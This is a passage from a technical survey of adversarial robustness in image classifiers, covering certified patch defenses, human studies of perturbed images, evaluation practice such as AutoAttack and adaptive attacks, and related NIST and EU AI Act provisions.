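The defense is certified for a clean picture if the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks. Suppose an attacker adds a patch, and let M be the mask that covers it. With M in place, the classifier gives the correct label whatever the second mask is, so the first step can't give a unanimous wrong answer. A wrong minority answer fails the third step, because adding M restores the correct label. If the majority answer is wrong, M's answer is in the minority and passes the third step, so the defense returns the correct label.

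36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough to cover a 32 by 32 patch in any position. Checking each mask alone and every pair takes 666 classifications, and two masks can hide about 16% of the picture. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser reaches 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the picture.

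*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) still called PatchCleanser the best certified patch defense for single-label classifiers. It extended PatchCleanser to images with several labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question. Later, *CertMask* (2025) studied how best to cover all patch positions with masks, and *MRCert* (2026) studied how to certify images that already contain a patch.

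### Which regional attacks do these proofs cover?

Whether a certificate covers an attack restricted to a region of the image depends on the size of the changes and the shape of the region. The table compares an ℓ∞ certificate at 4/255 with a certificate against one square patch covering 2% of the image.

| Attack | ℓ∞ certificate at 4/255 | Patch certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Background only, up to 4/255 | yes | no |
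| Up to 4/255 on the object and 20/255 elsewhere | no | no |
| One pixel, any color | no | yes |
| Five pixels, any colors | no | only if one square contains them all |
| One square patch of up to 2% | no | yes |
| Two such patches far apart | no | no |

The patch certificate covers changes within the square, including faint ones, whether the patch is on the object or beside it. It doesn't cover a long, thin strip that extends beyond the square, even if the strip has a smaller area. It also doesn't cover the reversible patches of Chen and colleagues, because they slightly alter the pixels around the patch to store data, and the proof assumes that everything outside the patch is unaltered.

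An ℓ2 certificate covers larger changes per color value when the changes are confined to a small region. With a radius of 1, it covers changes of up to about 0.66/255 to every color value in a whole ImageNet image, or up to about 4.6/255 within a square of 32 by 32 pixels. An attack that changes half the image by 4/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 4.3, so the certificate doesn't cover it, even if the attack leaves the object unchanged.

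## Do robust classifiers see what people see?

A certificate guarantees that a classifier keeps the same answer when a picture changes slightly, but keeping it is correct only if people would still give the changed picture the same label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) therefore distinguishes two kinds of error. A classifier is too sensitive if a small change alters its answer but not what people see, as in the usual adversarial example, and too invariant if a small change alters what people see but not its answer. Robust accuracy penalizes the first kind of error but counts the second as a success.

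### Changes that people notice and classifiers ignore

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) reported that they could change the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet picture without changing a network's hidden activations, the numbers its inner layers compute. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) looked for such changes up to a fixed size and found that classifiers trained to be robust were more vulnerable to them than ordinary classifiers.

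In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, changing 20 of a digit's 784 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but overly invariant classifiers still classify it as a 3. To make such images automatically, they looked for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and changed the original toward it. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labeled the results, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one.

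| ℓ∞ budget | How the pictures were made | Pictures whose label changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | automatically | 21% |
| 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | automatically | 37% |
| 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

One of the tested classifiers had a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the automatically made pictures at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof behind the certified accuracy is mathematically correct, but it wrongly assumes that no change within the budget alters the correct label.

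A constructed example shows how easily a classifier can earn such a certificate. Suppose a handwritten 3 has strokes of exactly 1 on a background of exactly 0. With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can dim the strokes to 0.6 and draw the missing parts of an 8 at 0.4. A person would probably see an unevenly drawn 8. A classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 still receives the original 3, whatever the attacker does within the budget. Its robust accuracy at 0.4 therefore equals its ordinary accuracy, and its answer here is wrong. (Rounding doesn't protect photographs in this way, because many of their color values lie close to a rounding threshold.)

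### Why a larger budget can make a classifier worse

For each picture, there is a smallest change that gives it a different correct label. If the budget is larger than that, a classifier can be robust at this picture only by giving a wrong answer somewhere within the budget. If the budget is smaller, the classifier may still react to larger changes that mean nothing to people. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph in which a change of ℓ2 length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple. Random noise of the same length is barely visible, so no ℓ2 budget can allow the noise and exclude the pineapple.

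A better measure of distance would solve this problem, but finding a perfect one is as hard as classification. If any two pictures of the same class were closer together than any two pictures of different classes, one could classify every picture correctly by copying the label of its nearest labeled example.

For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead human labelers, and they suspect that defenses trained at 32/255 are already too invariant. In the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, about 7% of the test pictures failed the validity check even at the usual 8/255. So higher robust accuracy at a larger budget can mean that a classifier has learned to ignore changes that would alter a person's label.

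On handwritten digits, even networks adversarially trained at budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these label-changing pictures than an ordinary network. On pictures whose label had changed at 0.3, the ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained at 0.3 never did. These percentages come from only about 20 pictures, but the other robust networks also did worse than the ordinary one.

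Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because standard test sets contain few pictures that would expose it. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and this feature withstands changes of 0.4, but it is a poor guide to digits in general because people can draw an 8 with thin strokes. Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the attacks used in training. This improved agreement with people, but networks trained against large perturbations still agreed with people less than the ordinary network did.

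### Recognizable gradients

Other evidence suggests that robust training makes networks more like people. Repeatedly changing a picture along the gradient to raise an adversarially trained network's score for a target class often makes the picture look like that class, while doing the same with an ordinary network usually produces a grainy version of the original. Researchers call this property of robust networks perceptually aligned gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it in classifiers made robust by randomized smoothing too, so it doesn't depend on adversarial training.

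More robustness doesn't always improve the gradients. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compares a network's gradients with separate estimates of how to change a picture to make it more probable as a natural image. The match was best at intermediate levels of robustness. On small ImageNet pictures, excessively robust networks were less accurate and their gradients matched the estimates less well, as one would expect if the networks had stopped responding to meaningful changes.

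Recognizable gradients also don't guarantee robustness, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution ensemble showed. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) proposes a more controlled test, which trains networks to have such gradients using only unaltered pictures, so any resulting robustness can't come from training on attacked ones.

### Images designed on robust networks

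If a robust network relies on some of the same features as people, changes designed to alter its answer should alter people's answers too. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), using nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. They ran PGD on ResNet-50 networks with and without adversarial training, then showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose a category.

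At an ℓ2 budget of 30, perturbations from a robust network led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real picture from the target category, within the same budget, didn't raise the rate above its baseline. The disruption was about the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it didn't depend on people seeing the image only briefly.

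A budget of 30 is large for robustness research. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 picture, it changes each color value by about 20/255, and it is about five times the greatest length a perturbation can have under ImageNet's usual ℓ∞ budget. It is still much less than the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130 according to Gaziv and colleagues. Perturbations had to be about twice as strong to affect people as much as they affected a second robust network.

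These pictures are not adversarial examples for people in the usual sense. If most viewers now see a dog, "dog" is arguably the correct label, and a classifier that still gave the original label would be too invariant. The experiment is strong evidence that robust training gives networks features that also matter to people. A training budget of 3 steered people toward a chosen category better than budgets of 1 or 10, which again suggests that an intermediate level of robustness is best.

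### Can adversarial perturbations mislead people?

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues asked whether people mislabel pictures that they would label correctly with more time. They could not compute gradients through a human brain, so they relied on attacks against neural networks transferring to people. They attacked ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates the eye's blurrier vision away from the center of gaze.

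Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten random patterns lasting 20 milliseconds each. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The perturbations changed color values by up to 32/255. This was visible, but anyone with unlimited time could usually still recognize the class. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the same perturbations upside down before adding them.

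People made more mistakes with the correctly oriented perturbations than with the control. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) puts the increase in this 38-person experiment at 4 to 9 percentage points (a 95% confidence interval), or about two thirds of a standard deviation. The perturbation might have caused these mistakes just by hiding important details, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested pictures for which both answer choices were wrong. For example, people might choose between "cat" and "dog" for an airplane perturbed toward "dog". They chose the attacker's label more than half the time in all three groups of classes, at a slightly larger perturbation budget of 40/255.

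Some of the effect remained in a later cat-and-dog test without a time limit. Veerabadran and colleagues found error rates of 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the control. They acknowledge that hidden details could explain some of this difference.

They then tested much smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255, with no time limit. In the most informative version, 389 people compared two altered copies of the same photograph. If the photograph showed neither a cat nor a truck, one copy might be perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". Some questions asked which copy looked more like a cat, and others which looked more like a truck. Because the pair stayed the same, a general preference for the clearer copy couldn't explain answers that changed with the question.

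On average, people agreed with the perturbation about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. At 2/255, they agreed on 52% of trials, while a network that hadn't been used to make the perturbations agreed on 85.3%. The effect on people is real but tiny, and it was measured in a forced comparison. When people classified a single picture instead, they made few mistakes even at 16/255.

These results suggest that some of the patterns networks rely on influence people slightly, which complicates the idea that people can't perceive them at all. The choice of attack probably matters, because attacking several networks at once favors patterns they share, as in the averaged perturbations of Menn and colleagues. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that one cat picture looked more like a dog when they attacked more networks.

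People can also guess how a network will label an image without perceiving the image the same way. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often anticipate how machines would label strange images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this success to educated guesses based on features such as color.

### Making two classifiers disagree

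Most attacks assume that the correct label stays the same. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, avoid this assumption by searching for pictures on which two classifiers confidently disagree. In its simplest form, their score for a picture x is

min{ p_A(a | x), p_B(b | x) },

where p_A(a | x) is classifier A's confidence in class a, and p_B(b | x) is classifier B's confidence in a different class b. The score is high only if both confidences are high. At least one classifier must then be wrong, and people can judge which.

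Golan and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient of a similar score. On CIFAR-10, two ordinary networks usually produced pictures in which people could recognize none of the classes. A network's apparent similarity to people depended on which pictures the test used. Across all the pictures, a hybrid network that also learns which images are probable predicted people's judgments best, followed by two adversarially trained networks and then the ordinary ones. On ordinary photographs alone, an ordinary network pretrained on ImageNet predicted them best.

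### When robust classifiers disagree with each other

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) applied this method to four robust ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. Their accuracies under AutoAttack at 4/255 ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. To get pictures with recognizable forms, Reznik and colleagues searched the outputs of BigGAN, a program that generates pictures from a list of random numbers and a choice of classes.

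1. Choose two classifiers and assign each a different target class, such as "lion" and "race car".
2. Generate 22 candidate pictures with BigGAN and compute −log p_A(a | x) − log p_B(b | x) for each.
3. Use the best candidates to guide the next set, for up to 500 rounds.
4. Repeat the search from eight random starting points, and keep the three pictures with the strongest disagreement.

This gave 1,008 pictures across six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of classes. Sixty people each judged 168 pictures without a time limit, with ten people judging each picture. They chose between the two target classes and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

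| Predictor | Pictures | Agreement with individual choices |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four classifiers | made against that classifier | 48.6–51.3% |
| One of the four classifiers | made against two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers | all | 67.3% on average |
| Another participant | all | 81.3% on average |
| Majority of the other participants | made against each of the four classifiers | 85.0–86.8% |

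Each choice agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers that a picture was made against, so their two rates add up to 100%, and the first row must average 50% over all four classifiers. One classifier could still have stood out. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the classifiers, that classifier scored 85.5–87.9%, which would leave the other three averaging about 38%. The first row therefore shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others, but it doesn't show that their answers are as uninformative as coin flips.

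The classifiers' agreement with people stayed near 50% even when all ten people gave the same answer, or when people said they were certain, so the pictures weren't merely ambiguous. On each picture where people agreed, one of two robust classifiers was therefore wrong. On a measure that also takes confidence into account, the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, showed a weak match with people, but the two transformers showed no significant match.

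The experiment can't show how often these mistakes occur in ordinary photographs, because it searched for pictures on which the classifiers disagree. Suppose two classifiers agree with people on 99.9% of photographs and make different mistakes on the rest. The search would find those rare mistakes, and both classifiers could score about 50% on the pictures it found. The search also wasn't limited to pictures near a photograph, so the mistakes don't contradict the classifiers' measured robustness at 4/255, which covers only small changes to test photographs. People can classify many pictures far outside that range.

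The 17 other classifiers give a fairer comparison because nobody had designed the pictures to mislead them. They agreed with individual people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with each other. Some of this gap may still come from how the pictures were selected. Every picture had to mislead at least one robust classifier, but none had to mislead any particular person, and similar training could give the other classifiers similar weaknesses.

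Reznik and colleagues tested no ordinary classifiers, so robust training may still bring networks closer to people without closing the gap. Salvatore and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured dimension. Among the 17 classifiers, accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack ranged from 42.3% to 64.4% and did not correlate significantly with agreement with people. Seventeen classifiers are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the data provide no evidence that classifiers with higher robustness scores agree more with people.

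## What would an evaluation have to show?

A high robustness score is evidence of robustness only to the kinds of change that the evaluators tested. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for testing robustness claims, including a checklist. They warned against following the checklist mechanically, because a useless defense could pass every item and adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses known, fails some.

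### Choose a threat model that fits the use

Suppose a website uses a classifier to block indecent photographs. The uploader controls the whole file, can try again after a rejection, and gains only if the classifier labels the photograph harmless. A thick border or a sticker would work as well as an invisible change, provided people still want to see the picture. A test at 8/255 covers few of these options. If the classifier instead sorts parcels from camera images of a conveyor belt, an attacker can't edit the pixels but can put a sticker on a parcel, so a patch test would be more informative.

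Carlini and colleagues ask anyone who presents a defense as a security measure to describe a realistic attacker and to justify the norm and the budget. Evaluators should stay within the stated limits. If a defense claims robustness up to an ℓ2 length of 1.5, an adversarial example whose perturbation has an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 doesn't necessarily refute the claim, because the perturbation's ℓ2 length can reach 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image. The example may still show that the defense has little practical value.

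Some classifiers can reject an image instead of labeling it. A classifier that rejects every image makes no mistakes, so evaluators also need to report how often the classifier they are testing rejects unperturbed images.

### Give the attacker full knowledge

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the attacker should know every part of the defense. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing only against an attacker who is unaware of the defense. They make an exception for a secret that is easy to replace and that nobody can work out by querying the classifier. New random numbers for each picture meet both conditions. A fixed list of random numbers added to the network's scores does not, because an attacker can compare the scores with the expected ones and subtract the difference.

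### Run AutoAttack

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defense. It needs no tuning and consists of four attacks:

1. Auto-PGD (APGD) with the cross-entropy loss, run once as an untargeted attack.
2. APGD with a different loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces one of those nine classes and succeeds if that perturbation is within the budget.
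4. Square Attack, a random search that needs only the network's scores and makes up to 5,000 queries per picture.

The first three attacks use gradients and take 100 steps per run. To save time, each later attack runs only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier ones.

APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget, or 16/255 for a budget of 8/255, and first checks its progress after 22 of the 100 steps. If fewer than three quarters of those steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and continues from the image with the highest loss so far. It repeats this check at shorter and shorter intervals, and also halves the step size if the highest loss has stopped rising. Starting with large steps lets it search the whole range the budget allows before it refines the best result with smaller ones.

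The second attack uses the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. With z for the network's scores, y for the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the highest and third-highest scores, the untargeted form is

DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ).

If the correct class has a score of 20 and the next two have 5 and 2, the DLR is −15/18, or about −0.83. Dividing every score by ten leaves the DLR unchanged, so a defense can't flatten this loss by rescaling its scores, as it can with cross-entropy. A positive value means the classifier misclassified the image. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that compares the correct class with one chosen wrong class.

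Croce and Hein combined four attacks because each can fail badly on some networks. The table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracy that remained after each attack alone and after all four.

| Defense | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
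| Jacobian regularization | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| K-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

FAB found no adversarial examples for k-winners-take-all, while Square Attack found more than any of the gradient attacks. APGD with DLR was the most reliable attack across all the networks. It was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best single attack, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on at least one network.

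AutoAttack is less reliable on some classifiers, so Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds from RobustBench: those whose gradients are mostly zero, those that make random choices, and those that solve an optimization problem for each image. AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result, which suggests gradient masking.

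### Add attacks designed for the defense

According to Athalye and colleagues, an adaptive attack should target the finished defense. If the designers then change the defense, they need a new adaptive attack. The final attack loses its value as a test if they keep adjusting the defense until it passes.

An evaluation can include adaptive attacks and still overestimate a defense's robustness. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defenses whose designers had tried such attacks themselves (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). They found no single strategy that worked on all thirteen and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

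Evaluators can start by asking why the standard attacks might fail. If the defense adds a component to an existing network, they can attack the network without the component, confirm that the attack works, and then put the component back. If the defense makes random choices, they can first fix those choices, confirm that the attack works, and then restore the randomness. Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying any new attack on a defense that others have already broken. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the new defense is no evidence of robustness.

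### Check that the attacks are working

Many faulty evaluations give results that are impossible or very unlikely for a working attack. The following checks come from Carlini and colleagues.

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | Accuracy falls further |
| Restart from ten or more random points | Accuracy falls noticeably |
| Compare many steps with one step | The one-step attack does better |
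| Raise the budget in stages | Accuracy rises at some stage |
| Raise the ℓ∞ budget to 0.5 | Accuracy stays above guessing |
| Remove the limit on the perturbation | Some pictures survive |
| Run attacks that don't use the network's gradients | They fool pictures that survived the gradient attacks |
| Try 10,000 random perturbations per picture | They fool pictures that survived the attacks |

At a perturbation limit of 8/255, gradient attacks usually stop improving within 100 to 1,000 steps, but attacks on some defenses have needed a million. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so saving computation is a poor reason to stop early.

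The checks with very large budgets work because the correct result is known in advance. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, every image can become the same gray square, so robust accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%. Without any limit, the attacker can replace an image with one from another class, and accuracy should fall to zero. If accuracy stays at 30%, the attack is faulty, and its results at 8/255 aren't trustworthy either.

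Passing these checks rules out common faults but doesn't show that the attack is the best possible. Two attacks can both converge and still miss the same adversarial examples.

### Combine the attacks picture by picture

Suppose 700 of 1,000 pictures survive attack A, 690 survive attack B, and 640 survive both. Robust accuracy is then at most 64.0%. Reporting 69.0%, the accuracy under the stronger attack, B, would count as robust 50 pictures that attack A fooled.

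Evaluators can't work out how many pictures survive every attack from the separate totals for each attack. If 700 of 1,000 pictures survive one attack and 690 survive another, the number that survive both could be anything from 390 to 690. Evaluators therefore need to record which pictures each attack fooled. The same applies to restarts, target classes and choices of loss. For bilateral adversarial training, the strongest single attack left 31.19% of pictures correctly classified, and all four attacks together left 29.35%.

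Counting an attack as successful if any attempt causes an error can make a randomized classifier look weaker than it is. Suppose the classifier mislabels a picture in 5% of runs without any attack. If an evaluator tries 100 perturbations that have no effect, once each, the attack appears to succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. To avoid this, the evaluator can select the best perturbation first and then measure the classifier's error rate on it in new runs.

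### Report the sampling error

Even a perfect attack gives an uncertain result on a small sample. Reznik and colleagues list a robust accuracy of 62.3% for a Swin-L network on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The standard error is

√( 0.623 × 0.377 / 1,000 ) ≈ 0.015,

so the usual 95% range is about 3 percentage points either way. RobustBench's ImageNet list gives what appears to be the same network 59.56%, which is within that range. With all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, the leader's 73.71% has a margin of about 0.9 points.

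This margin of error covers only the choice of test images. Weak attacks add a separate error, which always makes the measured robustness too high.

A comparison of two networks can be more precise if both are tested on the same pictures. On the same 1,000 pictures, ConvNeXt-L scored 60.1%, which is 22 fewer correct than Swin-L. Suppose the networks differed on only 100 pictures, with Swin-L right on 61 and ConvNeXt-L right on 39. The gap would then be about 2.2 standard errors and probably real. If they differed on 300, split 161 to 139, it would be about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. The published percentages don't show which case holds, which is another reason to publish the result for each picture.

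### Let others test the classifier

Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the code and the exact network used in the evaluation, with a one-line command that runs the whole defense. Without these, testers have to rebuild the defense. In the 2018 study of nine defenses, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them. A company that can't publish its network could still give outside testers full access to it.

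Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack themselves on networks submitted to RobustBench. They may temporarily list a result for a network they don't have, but they mark it as unverified. Independent retesting was rare in 2019, when Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper re-evaluating old defenses for every ten proposing new ones.

### Add certificates where they exist

For one CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, proofs show that robust accuracy on the test pictures is at least 32.24%, and attacks show that it is at most 32.64%, so it is known to within 0.4 points. The leader's 73.71% has no matching lower bound because RobustBench doesn't measure lower bounds. But the certified network labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, so knowing its robustness precisely doesn't make it a better classifier.

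Each certificate covers a single image, so the share of test images that can be certified is only an estimate of the share for new images, and it holds only if the new images resemble the test set. If certification is fast enough, a system can instead compute a certificate for each image it receives.

### Test regions separately

An attack on the whole image can miss perturbations within its budget that change only the object or only the background, so region tests are partly a check on the main attack. Evaluators fix the mask before the attack begins and apply it at every step, because masking a finished perturbation gives a weaker attack. They also need control regions of the same area at random positions, because a larger region lets the attacker change more pixels.

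If a classifier labels 640 of 1,000 pictures correctly under a whole-picture attack, and a background attack fools it on 12 of those, its robust accuracy is at most 62.8%, and the whole-picture attack was too weak. A background attack that fools the classifier on no new pictures still counts against a claim that it bases its answers on the object if, used alone, the attack lowers accuracy from 80% to 50%.

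Patches need their own threat model because the attacker can choose where to place them. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels fits into a picture of 224 by 224 in 37,249 positions, and the attacker needs only one that works. An evaluator should therefore search for good positions and count the picture as fooled if the patch succeeds in any of them. Averaging the results over random positions would instead measure how well a patch works when the attacker doesn't choose its position.

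Evaluators can test transfer by averaging perturbations from many other networks, as Menn and colleagues did. If these averaged perturbations often succeed where a full-knowledge attack failed, gradient masking is a likely cause. If the classifier resists them, that is only weak evidence of robustness.

Large background edits exceed the usual perturbation budgets, so people have to confirm that the label still applies. These viewers should see the edited picture without knowing the classifier's answer, and evaluators should keep only the pictures on which the viewers agree. If an edit adds a second object, the viewers also need to say whether its name would be an acceptable label. Randomly chosen ordinary backgrounds make a good control because they show whether the classifier fails only when someone searches for a harmful background.

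| Test | Result that counts against a claim of robustness | Does RobustBench run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Object only, within the main budget | It fools pictures that survived the main attack | Not separately |
| Background only, within the main budget | It fools pictures that survived the main attack | Not separately |
| Patch of a stated size | It succeeds at any position | No |
| Averaged perturbation from other networks | It fools pictures that survived the main attack | Not as a standard test |
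| Background edit with a confirmed label | The classifier gives a label that people reject | No |

The first, second and fourth tests can refute a claim about the main budget. A patch or a large background edit can refute only a broader claim that the classifier is robust in use. Croce and colleagues listed patches, unseen attacks and limits in several norms at once as possible subjects for future leaderboards.

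### Test attacks that the defender did not train against

Real attackers can choose a method that the defender has never seen. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces a benchmark that imitates this with six attacks: artificial fog, snow, a texture called Gabor noise, elastic warping, changes to JPEG-compressed data, and perturbations with a limited ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes). The attacker optimizes the distortion in each one. For example, the fog attack searches for the fog pattern most likely to cause an error, which is a much harder test than random fog.

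A defense's score for one attack is its accuracy at six strengths, relative to networks that trained on that same attack:

score = 100 × ( sum of the defense's accuracies ) / ( sum of the best accuracies from such training ).

A score of 50 means the network is half as accurate as one trained on the attack would be. Kang and colleagues average the six scores. The table gives some of their results for networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes.

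| Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Score under ℓ∞ attacks | Average score on the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, length 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training helped against attacks not used in training. Raising the ℓ∞ budget from 8/255 to 32/255 improved the ℓ∞ score but made the network worse on the other attacks, probably in part because clean accuracy fell by nine points. An evaluator who tested only ℓ∞ attacks would have chosen the 32/255 network, which was the wrong choice for general use.

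*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 defenses against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. It divided each defense's accuracy under an attack by the best accuracy known for that attack, and reported both the average and the worst ratio. Suppose a classifier has 60% accuracy under color changes, where the best known is 80%, and 8% under warping, where the best known is 40%. Its ratios are 75% and 20%. The average of 47.5% looks respectable, but an attacker would choose warping.

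The 16 defenses did reasonably well on average, but under the worst of the 180 attacks, every one was less accurate than random guessing. The worst case is a severe standard because it includes every attack at its greatest strength, but real attackers can choose their method too. Dai and colleagues also measure how sharply accuracy changes between attacks of similar strength. For example, a network trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.50 shouldn't suddenly fail at 0.51.

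Progress since then is hard to measure because studies use different sets of attacks. *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) reports a best robust accuracy of 71.6% across unforeseen attacks on CIFAR-10, which isn't comparable with the 73.71% on RobustBench. The paper describes a newer suite of 18 attacks, but the ImageNet evaluation used only eight of them, at three strengths, to save computation. It also finds little theory to predict which new attacks a defense will withstand.

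No benchmark can contain every unforeseen attack. An attack is no longer unforeseen once it is published, because designers can train on it. Kang and colleagues ask people not to do so for this reason.

### A contest without a perturbation limit

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest in which attackers could submit almost any picture. Classifiers would have to tell birds from bicycles but could decline to answer. To qualify, they would have to label at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly and could decline on the rest. Attackers would receive the code and weights, and would win with any picture that all the human judges labeled the same way and the classifier confidently labeled as the other class.

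A single such picture would defeat a classifier. The first classifier to remain undefeated for 90 days would win half the prize money. Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that change pixels and one that rotates and shifts the picture. The main contest would begin only after researchers had clearly beaten these attacks. No results from the main contest appear to have been published.

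The rules avoid the problem of choosing a norm, because people judge each picture directly. They also make the realistic demand that a classifier decline to answer when it is unsure. But 90 days without a defeat would show only that the people who tried had failed, and a small prize might not attract the best attackers.

### What official texts ask for

In 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, published an updated taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, much as a threat model does, and calls adversarial examples "evasion attacks". It names adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the main defenses that have remained effective, and discusses their drawbacks. The taxonomy is voluntary and sets no minimum score.

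Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some biometric identification systems. These systems need an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their use. The article covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity and requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate". It uses "robustness" mainly for resilience to errors and faults, so a company could document robustness in the Act's sense without running any attacks, though it would still have to deal with attacks under cybersecurity.

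According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 15 does not specify a norm, budget or attack. The European Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to supply technical standards by April 2025. They had not finished by the end of that year, which the Commission gave as a reason for postponing the duties.

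NIST's categories help an evaluator describe the attacker, and the Act makes the provider responsible for choosing suitable protection, but neither text would settle whether 60% robust accuracy at 4/255 is good enough. The evaluator still has to supply the tests and explain why they fit the system.

### From a test set to a working system

Croce and colleagues warn that a good RobustBench score doesn't guarantee safety in deployment. They also found that robust accuracy varied widely between classes and was especially low for "deer" under ℓ∞ attacks. The overall score averages over all classes, so it hides these differences and is misleading if a system's most important class is also its weakest.

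Robust networks were also mostly underconfident, meaning that they were correct more often than their confidence scores implied. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 percentage points for the robust networks and 4 for a standard one. Rescaling the scores removed much, but not all, of this difference. Underconfidence matters if a system sends uncertain pictures to a person, because it could send far too many. Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks were also worse at recognizing pictures unlike anything in their training data.

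### A checklist for three different claims

"It survived these attacks" is a claim about a particular set of tests. It needs:

- a threat model with the norm, the budget and the attacker's goal and knowledge
- clean accuracy, and the share of pictures on which the classifier declines to answer
- AutoAttack, if the design is suitable, and adaptive attacks on the final version
- checks of convergence, restarts and very large budgets
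- a combined result counted picture by picture, with the sampling error
- the network and code, or full access for independent testers

"It is proved within this radius" is a claim about particular pictures. It needs:

- the norm and radius, or the size and number of patches
- the share of pictures that are both certified and correctly labeled
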